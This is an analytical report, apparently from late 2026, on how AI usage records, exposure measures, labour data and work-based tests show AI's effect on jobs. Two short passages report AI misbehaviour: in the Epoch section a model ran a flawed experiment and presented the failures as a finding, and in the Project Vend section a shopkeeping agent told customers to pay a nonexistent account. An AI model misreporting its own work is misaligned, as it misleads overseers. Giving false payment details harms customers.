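OpenAI publishes its figures through a data programme called Signals. Its newest release on work, *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), sorts requests from nearly 100 countries into 165 work activities. Like the tasks in Anthropic's index, these activities come from O\*NET, but they are much broader. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts single prompts, whereas Anthropic counts conversations. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common activity in the US was making decisions and solving problems, at 21.6% of work requests.

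As at Anthropic, use is becoming less concentrated in the most common activities. Across 74 countries, the top ten activities fell from 56.0% of work requests in early 2025 to 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Computer work has also shrunk as a share of chat. In the US, the category that includes programming fell from 11.7% to 6.7% of work requests in a year. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that coding help has fallen to 4.6% of all ChatGPT use.

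Nobody should conclude from this that people were giving AI less programming to do. The work data leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Codex was growing very fast. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that its weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. They studied Codex separately, in personal accounts, in company accounts and among OpenAI's own staff:

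| Accounts | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of text generated by Codex and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Companies and other organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

In personal accounts, only a small share of users use agents, but agents produce about a sixth of the text. All three groups had access to OpenAI's models, and Johnston and colleagues argue that differences this large must come partly from circumstances, such as whether the agent can reach the right files and whether anyone has time to review its work. During the same period, OpenAI launched Codex apps for Mac and Windows and opened Codex to free accounts. Growth in agent use therefore reflects both better models and easier access, and the study can't separate the two effects.

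In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2 December 2026), Mokski and Sarkar report that business users were sending three times as many requests to large reasoning models as seven months earlier. Use grew faster where models had improved more on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. This is some of the best evidence that usage follows capability. But GDPval tests individual models, so in this case the usage figures confirm improvements that an ordinary test had already detected.

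Microsoft's study is older, but some of its methods are better. Tomlinson and colleagues analysed 200,000 US conversations with the Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024, and labelled the user's goal and the AI's action separately. If someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, but the AI's action is to train someone to use it. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of labels did not overlap. Anthropic's index gives each conversation a single label, so it can't clearly separate helping with a job from doing one.

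They also allowed several labels per conversation, drawn from 332 general activities. One of these, "Analyze market or industry conditions", belongs to 29 occupations, including economists and marketing managers, so the classifier can assign it without identifying the user's occupation.

From these labels they calculated a score for each occupation:

score = sum of (*w* × *c* × *s*) over its activities.

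Here *w* is the activity's weight in the job, *c* is the share of conversations about it in which the AI completed the task, and *s* is the share in which the AI could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. An activity that makes up 20% of a job, with *c* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.5, adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08. Activities that account for less than 0.05% of use add nothing. The final score is the average of the results for user goals and AI actions.

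Tomlinson and colleagues found that using a cut-off other than 0.05% greatly changed the number of workers whose jobs appeared to be affected, but hardly changed the ranking of occupations. They conclude that usage data can be used to compare occupations, but not to estimate what fraction of the workforce AI affects. Their criticism applies to Anthropic's finding that 49% of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks performed with Claude. It is also relevant to observed exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI already does according to usage data. The 49% figure is also cumulative, so it can't fall if people stop using Claude for a task.

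### What a share can hide

An activity's share of AI use can fall even as the activity grows. The share of US work requests to ChatGPT that involved computers fell by 43% in a year, but if total work requests had doubled, the number involving computers would still have risen by about 15%. For early warning, the number of requests matters more than the share. If a hundred thousand companies started using AI to do their accounts, that would be important even if ten million new users asking for recipes reduced accounting's share of all requests.

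Seasonal demand can affect usage records as much as changes in the technology do. Until June 2026, each edition of Anthropic's index relied on a seven-day sample. Anthropic then began sampling every day and found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Comparing a sample from that week with one from February would have made the seasonal rise look like a large improvement in AI's ability to do accounting. Continuous sampling mostly solves this problem, though it will take at least a year to learn what usage is normal for April.

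Each company's records also cover only its own customers, and not all of them. Anthropic's API data exclude requests made to Claude through another company's cloud service. No company's records include the use of models that people run on their own computers. Customers also differ between companies. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, but Tomlinson and colleagues found much less of this work on Copilot.

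Studies of scientists show how hard it is to combine records from different companies. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis was the largest use, at 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Liao, Shan and Chatterji's *Science at the Frontier* (2026) studied 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. At Google, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues' *AI in Science* (2026) sorted 15 million Gemini interactions using a new list of scientific tasks, and reported general analysis, coding and manuscript preparation as typical uses.

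Anthropic counted sessions and OpenAI counted messages, so a long analysis would count once at Anthropic and many times at OpenAI. The companies also recruited different samples and defined task categories differently. Scientists may use Claude for data and ChatGPT for papers, as the results suggest, but the three studies can't be added together to measure how much science AI is doing.

Even one company's definitions change between releases. Anthropic's September 2025 edition added API data, the January edition added the five measures, and the June edition added a classifier for what each conversation produces. OpenAI's October release uses broad activities, while its *Work at the frontier* report matches each message to one of the more detailed activities within them. These changes are sensible improvements, but because of them, few measures have kept the same definition, product and customers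 for long enough to show a trend.

### Models that grade their own work

In the index, Claude judges whether it succeeded using only the transcript. This limits the success measure, even though it might seem the closest to capability. If the bicycle shop owner receives a convincing but wrong explanation for the fall in revenue, thanks Claude and leaves, the transcript still looks like a success.

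Microsoft also used an AI model to judge whether tasks were completed, but checked the results against users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Across work activities, the two measures had a correlation above 0.75. This is good evidence that the model's judgments reflect which kinds of work go better than others, but weaker evidence about the overall success rate, because few users leave ratings and those who do may approve of an answer before noticing its problems.

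A better grader can also make the graded model look worse. Suppose Claude completes 70% of tasks two years in a row. In the first year, the grader passes every success and half of the failures, so the published rate is 85%. In the second year, a better grader still passes every success but only a fifth of the failures, so the published rate falls to 76%. Someone who didn't know the grader had changed would think Claude had become less capable. To avoid this, a company would have to regrade old transcripts with the new grader or keep running the old grader alongside it.

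In the March edition, experienced users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer ones, and about 4 points more often after Anthropic accounted for the task, model, country and type of use. This is the most interesting result about success so far, but it has the same weakness. Anthropic suggests that people learn to use Claude better with practice, which is plausible. But experienced users may also write clearer requests, which make it easier for a grader to find that Claude has met them. People disappointed by Claude may also have stopped using it before reaching six months.

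Liao and colleagues instead measured users' behaviour, and found that scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests. This measure doesn't rely on a model to judge whether the answer was right, but a lack of follow-up is ambiguous, since a scientist who gets a useless answer may just give up.

### When one request runs for hours

The original index treated the conversation as a natural unit of work, which was reasonable when a person asked something and the model replied. An agent might now work for three hours on one instruction, and that work would count as one session, one human prompt or 400 API requests. If a developer changes the software so that the agent sends 200 longer requests instead, the API count halves even though the work is the same.

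Johnston and colleagues therefore treat the delegated workflow as the unit of analysis and measure how long agents run, how much text they produce and how long the task would take a person. The share of individual Codex users who had made at least one request that would take a skilled person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reported a share of 25.6% in June. An AI model estimated the hours, using a 0.1% sample of users who allow OpenAI to train on their data. The figure also reflects what people asked for, which may differ from what the agent finished.

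The figure in these studies most relevant to ecosystem-wide capability is that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. This shows that using several agents has become fairly ordinary among Codex users. But the figure counts agents that run at the same time, whether or not they work together. It would include three agents fixing unrelated bugs but exclude a chain of ten agents that each wait for the previous one to finish.

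Records from inside an AI company can be more detailed. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The Economic Index has no comparable figure for customers.

Usage records contain some hints about where agents may be interacting with each other. In the February API sample, the shares of use for automated sales outreach and for automated trading and market monitoring had each at least doubled in three months. In both kinds of work, the other party could easily be another machine, such as an agent that manages someone's inbox or another trading program. But the classifier labels only the task, so these shares don't show whether the other party is a machine or a person.

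Anthropic acknowledged in its June edition that AIs may increasingly deal with one another in ways that people and simple classifiers can't interpret. Better classifiers would help only with agents that use the same provider. If an agent running on Claude hires one running on GPT to check a contract, Anthropic's records contain a request that produced some text, and OpenAI's contain a request to review a document. The companies would need to attach a shared identifier to the job and compare their logs to recognise the two requests as one piece of work.

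## How much occupational work is automated, and do jobs and output reflect it?

Usage records show which tasks people bring to AI, but not how much of a job those tasks make up. To estimate that, researchers start from the list of tasks in each occupation and calculate what share AI could do, or already does. They use at least four versions of this share, all called "exposure", which can differ by tens of percentage points for a single job.

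### Four measures of the same job

In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors rated O\*NET tasks for theoretical exposure, meaning whether a language model could speed them up. A task scores 1 if a model alone could at least double its speed, 0.5 if the model would also need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Office and administrative occupations average 0.9. This group includes data entry keyers, who read documents and type the contents into a database.

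*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, Anthropic, 2026) measures observed exposure, which is narrower than theoretical exposure. The measure counts a task only if the task's theoretical rating is above 0 and Claude's work-related traffic contains enough of it. Automated use gets full weight and augmented use gets half, and an occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each takes. Data entry keyers score 67%, because Claude users often automate the occupation's main task.

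Two months earlier, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, had weighted coverage by Claude's success rate and each task's importance to the job. By this measure, data entry keyers were still among the occupations in which Claude seemed proficient at a large part of the work.

Reported exposure is workers' own estimate of the share of their tasks that AI could do entirely on its own. Anthropic asked roughly 9,700 Claude users for this estimate in the survey it launched in April 2026, offering five bands from "almost none" to "nearly all". Across occupations, the answers were generally higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. If data entry keyers follow that pattern, they would answer between 67% and 90%.

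A made-up clerk shows where the differences come from:

| Task | Share of time | Theoretical rating | Use of Claude | Claude's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing in data from documents | 60% | 1 | Automated | 80% |
| Checking entries against the source | 20% | 1 | Augmented | 50% |
| Matching records across two databases | 10% | 0.5 | Too rare to count | – |
| Scanning and filing paper | 10% | 0 | None | – |

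The clerk's theoretical exposure is 60 + 20 + 5 = 85%. Observed exposure is 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 70%. Weighting by success gives 0.8 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 58%. The clerk might give a fourth figure, perhaps because half the documents are stained and have illegible handwriting.

In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%, although observed exposure for computer programmers, who belong to that group, is 75%. Part of the gap has causes other than model capability. For example, Eloundou and her co-authors gave authorising drug refills their top exposure rating, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it. A pharmacy may have the technology but not be legally allowed to use it for this task.

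Theoretical exposure is limited as an early signal because it reflects the models of early 2023 and stays the same however much AI improves. Observed exposure has a related problem because it excludes tasks that scored 0 in 2023, even if agents now do them every day. It would therefore miss some of the newest abilities, though so far only 3% of Claude use falls on such tasks, so the omission is small.

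Reported exposure is the only one of the four measures that isn't limited to a single model or a single company's traffic, because workers can count agents from different suppliers in their answers. But the respondents are regular Claude users, and about 30% of them work in computer and mathematical jobs, which make up 4% of US employment. The result also depends on who replies, since people with at least 15 years of experience gave answers about 10 points lower than people in their first year. Close to six in ten respondents chose a higher band for the following year, a forecast that will be easy to check.

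The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects slower employment growth between 2024 and 2034 in occupations with higher observed exposure, with growth 0.6 points lower for every extra 10 points of exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory found no such relationship for theoretical exposure. Agreement with a government forecast is weak support for the observed measure, though, and actual changes in employment are a better test.

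### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks a fixed set of these firms monthly from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. It ranks occupations by theoretical exposure to AI and divides the ranking into fifths.

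Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three, a relative decline of about 19%. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth, so the data contain no sign of widespread job loss.

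Firms were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also ranked occupations by how people use Claude. Employment of the youngest workers grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where automated use was one standard deviation higher. Augmented use had no such association, and for workers over 40 it was associated with slightly faster growth. The result held when they used later releases of the Anthropic Economic Index. Differences between occupations may therefore be informative even if the average share of automated use, which has moved erratically, is a poor guide to progress.

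The study's headline number has risen with each version, but the versions are not directly comparable. The first, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline, and in November Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported 16%. Both figures were adjusted for shocks to individual firms, but the current 19% is not. By the current method, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. At METR's rate, time horizons would have grown about eightfold over those eleven months, so this series might not distinguish a fourfold improvement in agents from a tenfold one.

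The sample is also unrepresentative, because ADP's clients are larger than typical US firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but 2 points in the survey, and the survey gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources nearly agreed in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and disagreed most in education, health and public administration. The payroll study therefore looks fairly reliable for office-based industries but much less so for the country as a whole.

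### What other labour data show

Massenkoff and McCrory looked at unemployment instead, using the government's monthly household survey. They compared unemployment rates among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30% with none, a group that includes cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. The difference between the two groups' rates had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. The method can detect a change in this difference of about 1 percentage point, but not a much smaller one. It would therefore detect a rise in exposed workers' unemployment from 3% to 6%, a doubling like that of overall unemployment in the Great Recession.

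Anthropic did find a hint of weaker hiring. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, though the result was only just statistically significant. TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected its chart of this result a few days after publication because the labels for the two groups were swapped.

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the mix of occupations across the whole workforce, on the theory that any important restructuring would change it. According to Massenkoff and McCrory, it had found nothing remarkable by October 2025. That is compatible with the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, and their numbers there fell by 11%. Together, these figures imply a loss of about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample, which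 a measure of the whole workforce could easily miss.

More recent studies still disagree:

- Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Cleveland Fed commentary, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People there take longer to find jobs, but they don't lose them faster.
- A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for graduates with the most exposed degrees, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.
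- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined June to August 2026 and found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one did not change this.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. A graduate in an exposed subject who takes a café job shows up in the data as lower earnings but not as unemployment. New entrants also have no previous occupation, so it is hard to assign them to an exposed group.

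The evidence on pay is harder to interpret. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, report that real wage growth in exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023 while employment didn't change. The payroll study instead found a clear change in employment and hardly any in base pay. Edlich and Slok's largest effect, 24.3%, was among service workers, and they found no significant effect among top earners. This pattern is odd if AI is the cause, because the workers with the highest observed exposure earn 47% more than those with none.

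### Interest rates, over-hiring and other suspects

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates were generally not the ones most exposed to AI. Construction, for example, is highly sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. After accounting for this sensitivity, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 18 points. But the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it could understate the effect of interest rates on office jobs. The three economists also note that the gap kept widening after rates peaked. This argument is more convincing for short-term rates than for long-term ones, because real long-term yields rose again in 2026.

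Over-hiring during the pandemic explains some of the decline. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed, partly because office work could continue at home. Their relative employment has since fallen 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic rise by late 2022, and a simple correction should have ended there, but the other 17 points came afterwards. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference to the results.

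A general hiring slump is harder to rule out. *The AI boom hits its ‘final stages’ as Anthropic goes public* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes US hiring as stuck near 50,000 jobs a month. When firms neither hire nor fire, people looking for a first job suffer most, and employers in exposed occupations tend to recruit graduates in this age group. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI could itself be contributing to the slump.

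Remote work is another possible explanation, since firms may be reluctant to train beginners they rarely meet. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI in data from online profiles and job advertisements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow the same method with payroll records and still found an AI effect. They also found one in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. However, Fairlie and Wu saw some sign that unemployment in summer 2026 was linked to remote work.

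Controlling for education weakens the AI explanation the most. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the estimated decline, from 18 points to 9. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically significant. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less prepared. Alternatively, AI may be best at the written-down knowledge that degrees teach, in which case the comparison removes part of the effect it should measure. Occupations with few graduates support the AI explanation, because there too the most exposed jobs shrank while the least exposed grew.

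The most informative test would follow the same occupations in firms that adopted AI and in similar firms that didn't. ADP's records don't allow this because the firms are anonymous, and more years of the same data won't settle the question. As a substitute, Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped states by how much people there use Claude. They found that employment of the most exposed young workers fell most, by about 19%, in the states with the heaviest use. Those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies.

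Timing could also help distinguish the effect of AI on hiring from that of high interest rates. If AI is responsible, hiring in an occupation should weaken some time after agents become able to do its work, and this should happen at different times in different occupations. High interest rates would weaken hiring in many occupations at once, and hiring should recover when rates fall.

### Layoffs that firms blame on AI, and hiring they quietly cancel

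Some employers attribute layoffs to AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 54,836 such job cuts in 2025, or 5% of all the cuts that US employers announced. In February 2026 the share was about 10%. The 2025 total averages fewer than 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off or dismiss more than a million people a month.

This count is quick and easy to understand, but it depends on what employers choose to say. A company that overhired may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the extra workers unnecessary, while another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. The count also misses people whom companies decided not to hire, because companies don't announce those decisions.

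Interviews can capture companies' hiring decisions. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), which is separate from Microsoft's Copilot study of the same name, reports on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) summarises the employment results. Two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated their position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%.

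The effect on contractors may be larger. Nine of the companies had reduced outsourcing in areas such as software, customer service and legal work, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) adds that offshore contractors were among the first affected. US payroll and unemployment figures don't change when a US company stops paying a call centre in Manila, so they could miss an early effect of American firms' use of AI.

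Anthropic chose these companies for variety, not to represent the economy, and all are its customers, so the two-thirds figure can't support an estimate for US business in general. Managers are also guessing when they say what their company would have done without AI, though their guesses are better informed than an outsider's. The interviews are most useful for showing how hiring falls without layoffs, the pattern Kaymak and the payroll study found in much larger samples. Anthropic itself has been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions, as Wilmers and colleagues found.

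### Does output show it?

If AI does more of the work, firms should produce more, or produce the same with fewer people. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) tested this in software, where AI has advanced furthest. They used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, task tickets and calendar entries, and differences in when the firms adopted AI tools. Both coding assistants and coding agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but the firms' software output and employment changed by less than those gains suggest.

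Code review was the obstacle when developers used agents. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The slowest step limited output in these firms, as in weak-link models, so an agent that could review code reliably might now add more to output than one that writes it faster.

National productivity figures are a much less precise measure of AI's effects. They can change by more than a percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a recession that closes the least productive firms. Firms that are reorganising can also look less productive for a time. Some gains from AI never become output. Huxiu reports that an executive found employees hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs, so the company's production figures did not change.

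The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey measures AI use more directly by asking firms every two weeks whether they use AI, which makes its data timely. But the headline rate counts a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menu the same as an insurer whose AI agents settle claims from start to finish. The rate can therefore rise for years because more firms use AI for minor tasks, and it can stay flat while an insurer that already uses AI automates its whole claims department.

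### Early signal or late confirmation?

Publication is not the main cause of delay for most of these figures:

| Figure | Delay between data and publication |
|---|---|
| Theoretical exposure | Ratings still reflect models of early 2023 |
| Observed exposure | About four months (usage to November 2025, published in March 2026) |
| Coverage weighted by success | About two months (November 2025 to mid-January 2026) |
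| Reported exposure | Less than three months (survey launched in April 2026, published on 26 June) |
| Payroll study | About six weeks (June to 12 August 2026) |
| Monthly household survey | Usually about a week for the headline figures |
| American Community Survey | More than 18 months for the comparison in the payroll study |
| Announced layoffs | Days after the end of each month |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Usually a few weeks |
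| National productivity | Usually five or six weeks after the quarter, with later revisions |
| Interviews at 58 companies | No regular schedule |

The payroll series is the strongest candidate for a regular signal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues revise *Canaries in the Coal Mine* from time to time and update a public dashboard every month. A second monthly source, *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026), follows AI-related job loss through unemployment insurance claims. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite it for suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. Unemployment insurance covers nearly everyone who loses an ordinary job, but people generally need a work history to claim it. The tracker is therefore well suited to detecting mass layoffs but likely to miss much of the decline in first jobs, where the change seems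 to have begun.

All the employment and output figures would lag behind capability even if they were published instantly. The gap among young workers took years to reach 19%, and economists still can't say how much of it AI caused. The evidence that AI has begun to change work is reasonably good for junior office jobs and thin elsewhere. Weak junior hiring is more promising as a warning of later effects, such as large-scale layoffs, because a firm can cancel a vacancy long before it is ready to dismiss anyone.

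Hiring plans could change before AI capability does, but the change would be of limited use as an early signal. An insurer that takes on a trainee today expects to benefit in two or three years. If its managers believe that agents will be settling claims by then, they may stop recruiting trainees now, whether or not they turn out to be right. Junior hiring would then partly reflect expectations of AI, and exaggerated publicity could lower it as much as a real advance.

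## Can AI systems finish paid work from start to end outside a test?

Completed work that a client accepts is better evidence of AI capability than usage is. A usage record includes a request for a floor plan whether or not the plan is any good, but a client who pays for the plan and builds from it has judged it good enough and has something to lose if it isn't. Acceptance is still imperfect evidence, because clients overlook errors and some errors take months to show.

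Of the available evidence, tests built from real jobs are the furthest from ordinary commerce, because no client is waiting for the result. Trials in working offices and shops are closer. Field records of what happened to work after agents delivered it are the closest, but researchers have the least control in those settings.

### Tests built from real jobs

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 freelance projects, most of them from freelancers on the Upwork marketplace who sold samples of their past work. Each project has a brief, the input files and the professional's finished version. In one, the client wants a 3D model and photorealistic pictures of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut one. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200.

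Evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as the commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but agreement would be high even by chance because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

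| AI system | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The last three results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. When the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered them in early July, the top score was 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. The sampling error on 38 successes is about 5 percentage points either way, so the rise since launch is far too large to be due to chance. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, so the top score is probably out of date.

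Better models account for only part of the rise. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent to inspect the work as a demanding client would and send it back for revision. The center reports that this critic improves results, but doesn't give a score without it. The budget is also large compared with the median project price of $200, so on cheaper projects an agent could pass and still cost more than the freelancer.

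Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the center tried replacing the evaluators with an AI judge tuned to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge ranked models in nearly the right order, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge that can't reliably open the 3D file will miss this. Usage records in which a model judges success have the same weakness, and the gap between 17.9% and 6.3% shows how large the error can be.

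The index leaves out projects that require talking with the client, physical labour, or waiting to judge the result, as with improving a website's search ranking. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this index and two similar tests. They expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI can take over a whole profession.

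The research group Epoch AI tested models on somewhat less tidy tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The staff score the output against the checklist they would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but that the staff would have rejected or sent back every output. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models.

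Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models, however, reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

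Epoch's policy of removing solved tasks also affects the zero completion rate. Before publishing the October results, the staff removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and they now partly automate that step in their daily work. If a test drops the tasks that AI can finish, its completion rate will stay near zero however many tasks AI learns to finish. Counting the removed tasks as well would make such a test a better indicator.

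A model can meet 82% of requirements and still finish no jobs, because a job fails if any essential part fails. Suppose a project has 20 essential requirements and an agent's chance of meeting each is independent of the others. An agent with an 83% chance of meeting each requirement finishes about 2% of such projects. At 90% it finishes 12%, at 95% it finishes 36%, and at 98% it finishes 67%. Steady improvement on individual requirements can therefore produce a sudden rise in finished projects.

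The top score on the Remote Labor Index nearly doubled between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, found gradual improvement across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow areas. It drew on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI output on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. The two results may be compatible because most of these tasks are parts of a job, and improvement in the parts should show before the rise in completed projects. For early warning, the share of requirements met is more timely than the completion rate, though completion matters more to a buyer.

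### Trials in working offices and shops

A randomised trial can show whether AI helps people with work they would have done anyway. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after the study they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own time savings.

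METR repeated the study with later tools. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers 4% less, but neither result ruled out zero effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably speed developers up materially, and by more than the raw data suggest, because some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks when they expected AI to help a lot.

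Suppose, for example, that AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and does nothing for the other five. If the developer won't risk having to do the first five by hand, only the other five enter the study, and the measured benefit is zero. As the tools improve, developers withhold more tasks and the bias grows. Many developers also run several agents on different tasks at once, so the time a task takes no longer shows how much of the developer's time it used. METR now considers the trial design unreliable and is looking for other methods, including automated analysis of agents' transcripts.

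These trials measure AI's help with a job, which is a lower standard than finishing one. Businesses run by agents test completion more directly. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent chose stock, set prices, found suppliers and answered customers, while people did the physical restocking, and the shop lost money. The agent ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of drinks that cost $15 online, let staff talk it into discounts, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

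In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran shops in several cities and mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic gave the shopkeeper better tools, a second agent that designed and sold merchandise, and a third that acted as chief executive. The merchandise agent did well, but the chief executive was much less useful and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Requiring the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times before making an offer seems to have helped more than giving it a chief executive.

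Project Vend is useful evidence because it involved real money and unpredictable customers. But most of the customers worked at Anthropic and enjoyed trying to trick the AI shopkeeper, so it faced more manipulation than it would in an ordinary shop, and probably more forgiving customers. The project also covered only a few closely watched shops, so it can't show how often agents run businesses elsewhere.

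### Code that maintainers accept

Open-source software has the best public record of agents' finished work. An agent submits a proposed change to a project's code, called a pull request, and a maintainer merges or rejects it. The history, including later corrections, usually stays online.

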